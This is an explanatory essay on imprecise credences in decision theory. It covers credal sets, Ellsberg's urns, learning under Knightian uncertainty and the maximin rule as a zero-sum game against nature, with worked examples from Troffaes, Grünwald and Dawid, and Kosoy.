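# Imprecise credences as a zero-sum game between an agent and nature

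## What are imprecise credences, and which uncertainty survives more data?

An imprecise credence is a degree of belief represented by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. For example, a forecaster might put the probability of rain tomorrow between 0.2 and 0.5 without choosing a number within that range. Most theories model such a state as a set of probability distributions. This raises two problems: how to choose when the best option depends on which distribution in the set is used, and how the set should change as evidence arrives. In one much-studied answer to the first problem, the agent acts as if an opponent, called nature, picked the distribution in the set that is worst for the agent. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and engineers work with sets of this kind, and learning theorists have more recently built algorithms on them.

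Expected utility theory, the orthodox account, needs only one distribution. An option f yields a utility f(ω) in each possible state ω of the world, the agent has a probability p(ω) for each state, and it ranks options by

E_p[f] = Σ p(ω) f(ω),

where the sum runs over all states. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage argued that these probabilities need not come from statistics, because an observer can infer them from a person's choices. In Ramsey's illustration, a degree of belief of 1/3 goes with a readiness to bet at odds of 2 to 1. Savage wrote down axioms for choice, and anyone who obeys them chooses as if maximising expected utility under some single distribution. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) brings out how much this demands. The orthodox agent has an exact probability that global mean surface temperature will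 have risen by more than four degrees by 2080, and if the number is 0.75, there ought to be some reason why it is not 0.75001.

### Ellsberg's urns

A sharper difficulty comes from choices that no single distribution can explain. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked his readers to imagine two urns of red and black balls. One holds 100 balls in an undisclosed ratio, and the other holds 50 red and 50 black. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn and nothing otherwise. Most people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but whether the bet was on red or on black, they preferred to draw from the urn with the known ratio.

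Let p be the agent's probability of red from the unknown urn and q its probability of red from the known urn, and set the utility of $100 at 1 and of nothing at 0. The expected utility of a bet is then just the probability of winning it. The two preferences require

q > p (red), and 1 − q > 1 − p (black).

The inequality for black rearranges to q < p, which contradicts the inequality for red, so no pair of probabilities satisfies both. This holds even if the agent distrusts the stated contents of the known urn, because the argument does not depend on q = 1/2.

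If p ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and q stays at 0.5, a bet on red from the unknown urn has an expected utility between 0.4 and 0.6. So does a bet on black, because 1 − p covers the same range. An agent that ranks bets by their lowest expected utility (the maximin rule) values a bet on either colour at 0.4 for the unknown urn and 0.5 for the known one. It therefore prefers the known urn and is indifferent between colours, which is the pattern Ellsberg reported. Any interval with 0.5 strictly inside it would produce the preference for the known urn.

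Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People tend to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but they also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". With probabilities r, b and y, these choices require r > b and b + y > r + y. Cancelling y from the second inequality gives b > r, which is another contradiction. The choices violate Savage's Sure-Thing Principle, which says that a choice between two options should not depend on what happens in a state where both pay the same. Here both bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow. Now suppose r is 1/3 and b can lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3, with y making up the rest. The lowest probabilities for red, black, "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" are then 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and choosing the bet with the higher lowest probability in each pair gives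 the choices people tend to make. Ellsberg noted that a rule based only on the best and worst payoffs could not explain these choices, since every bet can pay either $100 or nothing.

It is debatable how much these choices show. Ellsberg collected his answers informally, without experimental controls. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson told him that they would follow the axioms, while Savage, when Ellsberg last tested him, wanted to keep choices that broke them. Later experiments have found the pattern in many subjects, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some recent ones suggest that it is rarer than people used to think. The same article reports Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein's alternative explanation that people who meet an odd bet suspect that whoever offers it has rigged the odds. A precise probabilist can model that suspicion in an ordinary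 game. A common choice can also be a mistake, and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa thought that people who break the axioms need more practice in following them. The urn choices do support the more limited conclusion that a person can have a stable and deliberate attitude to uncertainty that no single distribution represents.

### Credal sets and lower expectations

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents a state of belief. Convex means the set contains every weighted average of its members, and closed means it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. For an event A, the lower probability is the smallest value of p(A) over all distributions p in the set, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability of A equals 1 minus the lower probability of not-A, so the lower probabilities of all events determine the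 upper probabilities, and vice versa. For an option f, the lower expectation is the smallest value of E_p[f] over the set. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book is a standard reference, called this the lower prevision. The lower probability of an event is the lower expectation of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

One can also read these numbers as prices. The forum post *Imprecise Probability I* treats the lower probability of A as a price at which the agent buys a ticket that pays 1 if A happens, and the upper probability as a price at which it sells one. At prices in between, it does neither. A precise agent has no gap, so at any price it finds at least one side of the bet acceptable. The post compares the gap to the spread between buying and selling prices on a stock exchange, which widens around a company's earnings call because traders risk dealing with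 someone who knows more than they do.

The intervals for individual events leave out some of the information in the set. In the three-colour urn, black and yellow each have the interval from 0 to 2/3. The intervals alone don't show that "black or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3, because every member of the set that raises the probability of one colour lowers the other by the same amount. The width of an interval is also an unreliable measure of how little evidence supports it. If two equally reliable witnesses swear, respectively, that a coin favours heads and that it favours tails, there is plenty of evidence, but the interval can still be wide because they disagree.

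The requirement of convexity looks like an extra assumption. Suppose an agent knows that a coin came from one of two machines, one of which makes coins with a 1/4 chance of heads and the other coins with a 3/4 chance. The convex hull, which is the smallest convex set containing both distributions, also includes a fair coin, although neither machine makes one. For lower expectations this addition is harmless. Let m be the greatest lower bound of E_p[f] over the original set. A mixture with weight λ on p and 1 − λ on q has the expectation

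λ E_p[f] + (1 − λ) E_q[f],

because expectation is linear in the distribution. This is an average of two numbers that are each at least m, so it is at least m as well. With finitely many states, the expectation under a limit of distributions is the limit of their expectations, which also cannot fall below m. Since the enlarged set still contains every original member, its lower bound cannot rise above m either. So it stays at m. A bet on heads with the machine-made coin has a lower expectation of 1/4 before and after the mixtures go in. Closing the set has a further use, which is that some member now attains the minimum and there is an actual worst distribution to point to.

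For other purposes, taking the convex hull loses information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two events, X and Y, that are independent under each of two distributions. Each event has probability 1/3 under the first distribution and 2/3 under the second. In the even mixture, each has probability 1/2, but the probability of both is 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence would require. A convex set containing both distributions therefore cannot express an agent's certainty that X and Y are independent. In slides for a school on imprecise probability, Gert de Cooman starts with closed and convex sets and notes that the theory can later drop either condition, though an agent that ranks options by lower expectation has no reason to do so.

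### From Keynes and Knight to Walley

Doubts about numerical belief are older than the orthodox theory. In 1854 George Boole called it unphilosophical to claim that a numerical standard could capture the strength of an expectation. John Maynard Keynes observed in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but in either case adds to what he called the weight of the argument. One number cannot record both the probability and the weight. The orthodox agent assigns heads a probability of one half both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and for a coin that nobody has ever tossed. The agent can correctly reply that the two beliefs differ in resilience, since one more toss will barely change the belief about the well-tested coin but will change the other a good deal. However, this difference gives the agent no reason to prefer a bet on the well-tested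 coin.

Frank Knight, also in 1921, separated risk, where numerical probabilities apply, from unmeasurable uncertainty, where they do not. Writers now speak of Knightian uncertainty when the agent has no grounds to assign one distribution. Yet Knight did not expect the distinction to affect how people bet. He had considered almost the same two urns as Ellsberg, and he thought that someone who did not know the proportions would in practice have to act as if the colours were equally likely. Ellsberg found the passage long after he had begun putting his questions to people, and remarked that if Knight were right, the distinction would be of little interest where behaviour was concerned.

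The use of sets of distributions grew out of the idea that a reasonable person may be unable to compare two events or two options. Bernard Koopman developed a theory of such incomplete comparisons in 1940, and they can be represented by the set of all probability functions that fit the comparisons the person does make. nLab's *imprecise probability* credits the credal set to the philosopher Isaac Levi, in 1980, and its further development to Walley. Levi distinguished a belief that is exact but hard to introspect from a belief that is itself indeterminate. "Imprecise" here means the latter. If the agent had an exact probability and merely had trouble introspecting it, some single member of the set would explain its choices between Ellsberg's urns, but none does. The field now has its own society and summer schools. At one of these schools in July 2026, Martin made the strong claim, in *Statistics,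 imprecise probabilities, and possibilistic inferential models* (2026), that anyone who wants reliable, probability-like conclusions from data must use imprecise ones.

### What more data can remove

Ellsberg expected the set of reasonable distributions to shrink as observations accumulate, and it often does. Whether it must shrink depends on the source of the imprecision. The table gives the width of the interval (upper minus lower probability) for heads on the next toss, for four combinations of agent and coin.

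| Agent and coin | Before any toss | After 10 tosses | After 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed unknown chance, Walley's priors with s = 2 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.002 |
| Fixed unknown chance, every Beta prior | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance set anew each round within [0.4, 0.6] | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Coin that the agent knows to be fair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Walley's priors come from his imprecise Dirichlet model of 1996, which lecture slides from NC State (2022) set out for any number of outcomes. With two outcomes each prior is a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over a coin's unknown chance of heads. It has a mean t and a strength s, and it behaves as if the agent had already watched s tosses of which a share t came up heads. After n real tosses with k heads, such a prior gives heads on the next toss a probability of

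(st + k) / (s + n).

Walley fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. The agent therefore starts with the interval from 0 to 1 for the next toss, which represents complete ignorance. After k heads in n tosses, the interval runs from k/(s + n), as t approaches 0, to (s + k)/(s + n), as t approaches 1. With s = 2, seven heads in ten tosses give 7/12 to 9/12, or [0.583, 0.750]. Seven hundred heads in a thousand tosses give about [0.699, 0.701]. The width is s/(s + n) regardless of the number of heads, so it shrinks to zero as n grows.

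The choice of s matters mainly in small samples. A worked example on R-universe, a host for statistical software, uses Walley's bag of coloured marbles. After one red marble in six draws, the probability that the next is red is between 0.125 and 0.375 if s is 2, and between 0.143 and 0.286 if s is 1. A larger s makes the agent slower to commit itself.

An agent who admits every Beta prior instead of fixing s, which might seem more honest, never learns anything about the next toss. After the same 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, a prior with mean 0.01 and a strength of one million still gives heads a probability of about 0.011, while one with mean 0.99 and the same strength gives about 0.990. More tosses would move both of these, but the set contains even stronger priors, and for any amount of data some of them barely change. Each Beta prior does converge on the coin's true chance, but the set fails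 to narrow because there is no limit on how many tosses a prior in it can need.

Philosophers call this belief inertia, and it also appears with just two hypotheses. Evidence multiplies the odds between them by a fixed factor, the ratio of the probabilities they give to the evidence. If the agent's set contains every possible odds, multiplying all of them by three, say, gives the same set. Walley thought a vacuous starting point should be expected to give a vacuous conclusion, and pointed out that an agent with nearly vacuous priors can still learn. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, counts the failure to learn as an argument against ever spreading a credence over the whole interval from 0 to 1 because evidence is lacking. Others would change the updating rule so that the agent discards members of the set that gave the observed evidence an extremely small probability.

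All these remedies change the agent, which is the source of the problem. The coin has a single fixed chance, and anyone who starts with a bounded s can learn it from the tosses. After the same thousand tosses, an agent that admits every prior has an interval five hundred times as wide as that of an agent using Walley's set.

Suppose instead that nature may set the chance of heads anew before each toss, anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and that the agent knows this. If the agent counts 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the chance may have been 0.5 throughout, alternated between 0.4 and 0.6, or been 0.4 for the first half of the run and 0.6 for the second. Even if the agent had a complete record of the past chances, nature could still set the next one anywhere in that range. The frequency of heads need not settle down either. If nature holds the chance at 0.4 for ten tosses, at 0.6 for the next hundred,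 at 0.4 for the next thousand and so on, the running frequency eventually swings between about 0.42 and 0.58 forever. Probability theorists have studied processes like this, whose frequency stays within bounds but never settles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them among the possible grounds for imprecise belief.

Irreducible uncertainty here means Knightian uncertainty of this last sort, which remains however much data the agent collects. The agent can still learn about the range in which nature moves, but not where in that range the next chance will fall. For example, seven hundred heads in a thousand tosses would be more than six standard deviations above the number expected from a constant chance of 0.6, so an agent that saw them should conclude that it had the limits wrong. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, builds a theory of repeated choice on this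 distinction. Each action has a fixed credal set of outcome distributions that the agent does not know at the start, and an adversary picks a distribution from that set on every round.

An orthodox Bayesian will object that the agent could also put a prior on nature's behaviour. For instance, the agent could treat each round's chance as an independent draw, uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, which makes the probability of heads exactly one half every time. But that prior also makes the agent practically certain that the frequency of heads will converge to one half, and nothing in the description of the process supports this. A more elaborate prior could allow for drifts and cycles, but it would still turn each history into one exact forecast. If nature knew the forecasting rule, it could set the chance to 0.4 whenever the forecast was at least one half and to 0.6 otherwise, so every forecast would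 miss by at least 0.1. The Bayesian may fairly answer that few real processes are so adversarial, but this relies on a belief about how nature behaves, and an agent with Knightian uncertainty has no grounds for such a belief.

This uncertainty is different from randomness. The next toss of a fair coin is as hard to predict as any coin toss can be, and records of earlier tosses don't help. But the chance of heads is precise, so an agent can plan around it. Suppose an agent buys a ticket before every toss that costs 0.45 and pays 1 on heads. With the fair coin, it gains 0.05 per toss on average, and over 10,000 tosses its actual average will almost surely be close to that. With the coin whose chance nature resets, the expected result of the same policy can be anywhere from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.15 per toss, depending on the chances nature sets.

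## How does a choice under imprecise credences become a game against nature?

The maximin rule picks the option with the highest lower expectation. As a formula, with K for the agent's credal set and f_a for the utilities that option a yields, it is

max_a min_{p ∈ K} E_p[f_a].

The max is the agent's choice. One can treat the min as the move of a second player, nature, who picks p from K to minimize the agent's expected utility. The rule then becomes a rule for playing a game, so results about games apply to it.

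### The two players

A two-player zero-sum game has a set of strategies for each player and a payoff for every pair of strategies. One number per pair is enough because whatever one player gains, the other loses. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and the agent wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. If the agent always shows heads, it can guarantee no more than −1, because an opponent who expects heads will show tails. A mixed strategy is a lottery over the ordinary, or pure, strategies, such as showing heads or tails with equal probability, which gives the agent an expected payoff of 0 whatever the opponent does.

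The value of the game is the best expected reward that the agent can guarantee against every choice open to nature, which is 0 in matching pennies. Write U(x, p) for the agent's expected payoff when it plays the lottery x and nature plays p. A saddle point is a pair (x\*, p\*) from which neither player gains by departing alone:

U(x, p\*) ≤ U(x\*, p\*) ≤ U(x\*, p) for every x and every p.

In matching pennies the two even lotteries form a saddle point.

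Abraham Wald brought this idea from game theory into statistics. John von Neumann had proved the first minimax theorem, the central result about zero-sum games, in 1928. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) showed that a statistician's decision problem can be interpreted as a game of von Neumann's kind, and his article of the same title established that optimal strategies exist under rather weak conditions. In this game, according to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Statistical game*, nature's strategy is a random process, the statistician's is a rule for turning data into decisions, and nature's payoff is the statistician's loss. Wald's statistician minimises the maximum loss, which is the same as maximising the minimum gain once the signs are reversed.

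Wald's nature may use any process that the statistician's model allows, and any lottery over such processes. A credal set restricts nature further. If the set contains a single distribution, nature has no choice, and the maximin rule reduces to maximizing expected utility. If it contains every distribution, nature can pick the worst state, and the rule ranks options by their lowest payoff. Most problems of interest lie between these extremes.

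### Six gambles on one coin

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A coin has chance h of landing heads, and the agent knows only that h lies between 0.28 and 0.70. The agent may take one of six gambles, with payoffs in units of utility.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff | Lowest over the credal set | At h = 0.4 |
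|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4h | 1.12 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4h | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 + h | 2.28 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 − 2.5h | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 4.4h − 0.3 | 0.93 | 1.46 |

Each expected payoff is a straight line in h, so its lowest value must occur at one end of the interval. Gamble 3, for instance, earns 2.28 at h = 0.28 and 2.70 at h = 0.70, which gives it a lower expectation of 2.28. Gamble 5 pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, and no other single gamble guarantees as much. The maximin rule therefore picks gamble 5 if the agent has to name one gamble. (Other rules for credal sets give other verdicts on the same menu.)

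A lottery does better. Suppose the agent plays gamble 2 with probability λ and gamble 3 with probability 1 − λ. Averaged over the lottery, its payoff is

3(1 − λ) = 3 − 3λ if the coin lands heads, and
4λ + 2(1 − λ) = 2 + 2λ if it lands tails.

These are equal when 3 − 3λ = 2 + 2λ, which gives λ = 0.2. Both are then 2.4, so the lottery has an expected payoff of 2.4 for every h. Gamble 5 pays 0.05 less whichever way the coin lands, and Troffaes remarks that it should perhaps not count as optimal.

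No other lottery guarantees more than 2.4. When nature sets h = 0.4, gambles 2 and 3 both have an expected payoff of 2.4 and the other four have less. A lottery's expected payoff is a weighted average of these six numbers, so it can't exceed 2.4. Since the agent's lottery guarantees this amount, 2.4 is the value of the game, and the lottery and h = 0.4 form a saddle point.

Nature can find h = 0.4 by working out the best expected payoff the agent could get at each value of h if it knew that value. Up to h = 0.4, the agent would take gamble 2, whose expected payoff falls from 2.88 to 2.40 as h rises. Between 0.4 and 2/3, it would take gamble 3, whose expected payoff rises from 2.40 to about 2.67. Above 2/3, it would take gamble 1, whose expected payoff reaches 2.80 at h = 0.70. The agent's best response therefore earns least at h = 0.4, which makes this member of the credal set the least favourable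 distribution.

Gamble 5, the best single gamble under the maximin rule, never appears on the path, so no expected-utility maximiser would choose it from this menu, whatever probability they assign to heads. Such a maximiser could choose the lottery, because it ties for best at h = 0.4.

The limits of the interval do not affect the solution here. The lottery earns 2.4 even if h is 0 or 1, so an agent that knew nothing about the coin would play it too. Better information helps only if it excludes 0.4. If the agent learned that h was at least 0.45, the least favourable chance would move to 0.45, where gamble 3 is the only best response. Gamble 3 alone would then guarantee 2.45, so the agent would not need a lottery.

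### The minimax theorem

That the agent's best guarantee and nature's best limit came out at the same number was not luck. Let X be the agent's set of strategies and K nature's. The minimax theorem is the result that, if both sets are convex and compact and U(x, p) is linear in x for each p and linear in p for each x, then

max_{x ∈ X} min_{p ∈ K} U(x, p) = min_{p ∈ K} max_{x ∈ X} U(x, p).

On the left, the agent commits to a lottery first and nature responds. On the right, nature commits first and the agent responds. Kosoy describes the value both ways, as the best the agent can guarantee without knowing the other player's strategy and as the best it can guarantee when it knows that strategy but an adversary chose it.

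With finitely many states and options, a choice under a credal set meets all the conditions for the game to have a value. The lotteries over a finite list of options form a convex and compact (closed and bounded) set. A credal set is also convex and compact, since it is closed and convex by definition and bounded because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Expected utility is an average over the agent's lottery and over nature's distribution, so it is linear in each. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove a version of this result for infinitely many options. The game still has a value if losses are bounded, but a further closure condition is needed to guarantee that some lottery attains it.

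One half of the theorem needs no conditions at all. For any x and p,

min_{p′} U(x, p′) ≤ U(x, p) ≤ max_{x′} U(x′, p).

The left end depends only on x and the right end only on p. Choosing the x that maximizes the left end and the p that minimizes the right end shows that the agent does at least as well when nature commits first as when the agent does.

The other half depends on convexity. Let v be the right-hand side of the theorem, so that against every p in K some option earns at least v. Each p in K gives a list of the options' expected payoffs minus v. These lists form a convex set because expectation is linear in p. Each has at least one nonnegative entry. The lists with only negative entries form another convex set.

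A hyperplane separates any two convex sets with no point in common. Here it gives each option a weight, so that the weighted sum is at least zero for every list from K and at most zero for every all-negative list. No weight can be negative, because an all-negative list with a large enough negative entry in that position would then have a positive sum. If we rescale the weights to add up to 1, they form a lottery that earns at least v against every p in K. For the coin, v is 2.4 and the entries for gambles 2 and 3 are 1.6 − 4h and h − 0.4. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, they sum to zero for every h.

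The conditions fail easily, as in a game where the agent wins 1 for correctly calling a toss of the machine-made coin, whose chance of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4. The agent can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2 by calling heads or tails with equal probability. But if nature may choose only between the two machines and must reveal its choice, the agent calls the likelier side and wins with probability 3/4, so the two sides of the equation are 1/2 and 3/4. Once the set also contains the mixtures, nature can pick a fair coin, and both sides equal 1/2. The mixtures therefore give this game a saddle point, although they made no difference to lower expectations. Grünwald and Dawid use the same fact to conclude that nature never needs to randomise when the set is convex, because the average of its lottery is already in the set.

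Linearity in the agent's strategy matters too. Suppose the agent and nature each name a number between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the squared difference. If the agent names its number first, nature matches it and the agent gets nothing. If nature goes first, it does best to name 1/2, and the agent gets 1/4. The squared difference is not linear in the agent's number. But if the agent may use a lottery, it can name 0 or 1 with equal probability and get at least 1/4 on average, whatever nature names. The expected payoff is linear in the lottery's probabilities, so the equality holds again.

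### Does nature see the draw?

In the six-gamble game the agent announces a lottery, nature picks h, and only then does the lottery select a gamble. The 2.4 depends on this order. Suppose that nature could wait for the draw. If gamble 2 came up, nature would set h to 0.70 and the agent would expect 1.20. If gamble 3 came up, nature would set h to 0.28 and the agent would expect 2.28. The lottery would then be worth

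0.2 × 1.20 + 0.8 × 2.28 = 2.064,

which is less than gamble 5 guarantees. No other lottery would beat gamble 5 either, because each would earn an average of the gambles' lower expectations, none of which exceeds 2.35.

| What nature knows when it picks h | What the agent should do | Guaranteed expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the agent's choice | Gamble 2 with probability 0.2, gamble 3 with 0.8 | 2.40 |
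| The lottery, but not the draw | The same | 2.40 |
| The gamble that the lottery selected | Gamble 5 | 2.35 |

The agent loses nothing by telling nature the lottery's probabilities, because the lottery earns 2.4 at every h. Randomising helps only if nature must commit before it knows the outcome of the draw. Grünwald and Dawid ensure this by assuming that nature takes no account of the action chosen, so the players in effect move at the same time.

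In general, the two orders correspond to two ways of valuing a lottery that gives option i the probability x_i:

min_p Σ x_i E_p[f_i] if nature picks p before the draw, and
Σ x_i min_p E_p[f_i] if it picks p afterwards.

The minimum of an average is never below the average of the minima, so an agent never prefers nature to move last. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) derives a valuation that uses the average of the minima, called "expected MEU" after maximin expected utility, from an axiom that the agent is neutral towards randomising in advance. Such an agent does not gain from the lottery in Troffaes's example.

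The order also changes what one should make of Ellsberg's two urns. With the probability p of red anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a maximin agent valued a bet on either colour from the unknown urn at only 0.4. But if the agent may pick its own colour, it can toss a fair coin to decide. Its probability of winning is then

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

for every p, the same as with the known urn. Someone has already filled the urn, so nothing in the situation allows nature to respond to the toss. A maximin agent that has a coin to hand and can choose its colour therefore has no reason to pay extra for the known urn. Ellsberg's preferences make sense under the maximin rule if the colour is set in advance, or if the agent treats nature as moving last even though the urn cannot.

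Kosoy points out that allowing lotteries needs no new theory, because one can count every lottery as an option. But this also fixes the order of moves, since nature must then respond to the lottery as a whole and not to the draw. In her own theory of repeated choice, nature picks a separate distribution for each action, so its pick can depend on which action is drawn. Randomising therefore gains the agent nothing unless the lottery is itself one of the actions.

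### The least favourable distribution is not a belief

The left half of the saddle-point condition, U(x, p\*) ≤ U(x\*, p\*), means that the agent's strategy is a best response to p\*, so an agent that was certain of p\* and maximised expected utility could make the same choice. Grünwald and Dawid prove this for a wide class of problems. It suggests a shortcut in which the agent finds the least favourable distribution, adopts it as a precise credence, and ignores the rest of the set.

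The shortcut can fail even within a single decision. An agent that is sure that h is 0.4 is indifferent between gambles 2 and 3 and every lottery over them. It might take gamble 2, which earns only 1.20 if h is 0.70. Only one of the best responses to 0.4 guarantees 2.4, and to identify it the agent has to check how the responses perform under the other members of the set. Grünwald and Dawid give a starker case, in which the agent has to guess which of two outcomes will occur and nature may pick any distribution over them. The least favourable distribution gives the outcomes equal probability, and every way of guessing is a best response to it. Finding that distribution is therefore "of no help whatsoever" in finding the safest way to guess.

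A more serious problem for the shortcut is that the least favourable distribution depends on the stakes. In the next table, the credal set for Troffaes's coin is the same in every row, and only the menu of gambles changes.

| Gambles on offer | Least favourable h | Value | Agent's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.28 | 1.12 | Gamble 1 |
| 2 only | 0.70 | 1.20 | Gamble 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | Each with probability 0.5 |
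| All six | 0.40 | 2.40 | Gamble 2 with 0.2, gamble 3 with 0.8 |

If the least favourable h were the agent's credence in heads, that credence would change whenever the menu of gambles changed. The agent's prices cannot come from a single distribution either. Separately, gambles 1 and 2 are worth 1.12 and 1.20 to it, a total of 2.32, but together they pay 4 whichever way the coin lands. Nature lowers the value of gamble 1 by choosing a low h and the value of gamble 2 by choosing a high h, so it cannot do both at once.

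Grünwald and Dawid's main result shows the same dependence for a large family of problems, and it also explains where a familiar rule for choosing probabilities comes from. Let the agent's task be to forecast. It announces a probability q for heads, and its loss is −log₂ q if the coin lands heads and −log₂(1 − q) if it lands tails. This is the logarithmic loss, which is small when the forecast gave the actual outcome a high probability. If the true chance is h, the expected loss is lowest when q = h, and it then equals the Shannon entropy

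H(h) = −h log₂ h − (1 − h) log₂(1 − h),

a standard measure of how uncertain the outcome is. Nature wants even the best forecast to do badly, so it picks the member of the credal set with the highest entropy. Between 0.28 and 0.70 this is h = 0.5. The agent forecasts 0.5 and loses exactly 1 bit on either outcome. If it forecast 0.4 instead, the least favourable chance in the six-gamble game, its expected loss could be as high as 1.15 bits, at h = 0.70.

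In a practical version of this game, the agent designs a binary code for the possible outcomes and loses one unit for each digit it sends. Short codewords for some outcomes force longer ones for others, just as a forecast cannot give every outcome a high probability. The expected length of the best code is close to the entropy. An agent that doesn't know how often each outcome will occur can protect itself by designing the code for the entropy maximiser.

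It is easiest to see why the entropy maximiser is safe when the agent knows only an average. Suppose that a quantity takes the value 0, 1 or 2, and the agent knows only that its mean is 10/7. Among all distributions with this mean, the one with the highest entropy gives the three values the probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. An agent that announces this forecast loses log₂ 7 − x bits when the value is x, so its expected loss is log₂ 7 − 10/7, or about 1.38 bits, under every distribution with the right mean. Grünwald and Dawid call such a strategy an equaliser, and the lottery over gambles 2 and 3 is another example. Nature cannot raise the agent's expected loss by choosing a different distribution with this mean, and if nature picks the entropy maximiser, no other forecast gives the agent a smaller expected loss, so the two choices form a saddle point.

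Choosing the distribution of maximum entropy is a widely used but disputed way to turn partial knowledge into a single distribution. The game gives a rationale for this rule that depends on using logarithmic loss. Flemming Topsøe described the connection for Shannon entropy more than twenty years before Grünwald and Dawid extended it to other losses. They define the generalised entropy of a distribution as the lowest expected loss an agent could achieve if they knew the distribution. Each decision problem then has its own entropy, and whenever a saddle point exists, the least favourable distribution maximises that entropy over the credal set.

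Different entropies can have very different maximisers. If nature can choose any distribution over 0, 1 and 2, the least favourable one under logarithmic loss gives each value a probability of 1/3. Suppose instead that the agent must name a number, and its loss is the square of its error. The best answer to a known distribution is the mean, so the generalised entropy is the variance, which is highest when 0 and 2 each have probability 1/2. The agent names 1, and its loss is never more than 1. The value 1 has a probability of 1/3 in the first problem and zero in the second, though the agent has the same information in both. An agent that believed the second distribution would bet any sum against the value 1, which nothing it knows would justify.

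Grünwald and Dawid prove theorems that connect maximising entropy with playing the game, but they take no side on whether anyone should do either. The theorems therefore support maximising entropy only for readers who already find worst-case reasoning convincing.

### What nature stands for

In some applications nature is a real opponent. In a card game, for example, the other player gains what the agent loses, and the credal set describes the moves that player can make. In other applications there is no opponent. Kosoy writes that the mathematics is the same in both cases, but that the opponent in a game is an actual agent or algorithm, whereas in decision theory with credal sets it is "just a mathematical representation of risk-aversion" towards the Knightian part of the uncertainty. Ordinary risk aversion, such as preferring a sure $50 to an even chance of $100, is already part of the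 utility function, so nature represents only caution about which distribution applies.

The second reading is more plausible for a coin. The least favourable chance of heads moved from 0.4 to 0.5 when the agent stopped gambling and started forecasting, but the coin stayed the same. An opponent who controlled the coin and knew the stakes would change its chance of heads in this way. On the second reading, nobody changes the coin, and 0.5 is a step in the agent's calculation.

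The guarantee does not depend on what nature is. The lottery in Troffaes's example earns 2.4 whether a hostile croupier chose the coin's bias or it came from careless minting. To get this guarantee, the agent gives up the chance to earn more, such as the 2.6 that gamble 3 would earn if h were 0.6. How much that chance matters does depend on what nature is. The agent should not hope for h = 0.6 against a competent opponent who is trying to hurt them, but a coin may well have that bias.

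The two readings also differ over the order of moves. A live opponent either can or cannot see the agent's draw, and the agent can try to find out which, or try to hide the draw. If nature is only a way to express caution, there may be no such fact, and the choice between 2.40 and 2.35 depends on how cautious the agent wants to be. The physical set-up still provides some guidance, because a bias that was present in the coin before the draw cannot have been affected by it.

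The literature on imprecise probability also includes other games. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) sets out Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's theory, in which a player called Sceptic bets against a player called Reality. The theory derives upper and lower prices from the capital Sceptic would need to cover a payout however Reality moves.

How much the game explains is an open question for infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Kosoy and others have built on sets of distributions. In the 2023 forum post *$500 Bounty/Contest*, Wentworth offered a prize for an account of the theory in the language of game theory. He guessed that an infra-Bayesian agent is an ordinary Bayesian that models its environment as a zero-sum game, and that the existing presentations rederive much of game theory in needlessly abstract terms. In his sketch of a translation, the max is the agent's decision, the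 min is the adversary's, and the set is convex because the adversary can randomise. He also offered to pay for an explanation of where the translation fails. A commenter reported that Kosoy had said in conversation that the game-theoretic view basically works and that she had a result on the equivalence. This is second-hand evidence, but it fits what she writes about credal sets in her thesis. The adversary in Wentworth's sketch chooses a whole environment, which assigns a distribution over outcomes to every policy the agent might follow, rather than just the bias of a coin.

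## Why rank options by their worst expected result?

An agent can use the game against nature to find the option with the highest lower expectation, but the game doesn't justify choosing that option. The agent could instead rank options by their best expectation or by an average of the best and the worst, or leave some options unranked. Defenders of the maximin rule, which selects the option with the highest lower expectation, have argued for it from axioms about preference. Walley's account of prices supports the lower expectation itself, but gives weaker support for ranking options by it.

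### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, listed conditions on preferences and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if maximising the lowest expected utility over some set of distributions. Savage had earlier given expected utility the same kind of foundation. Their motivating case is the preference for betting on Ellsberg's urn with known proportions, which the maximin rule reproduces.

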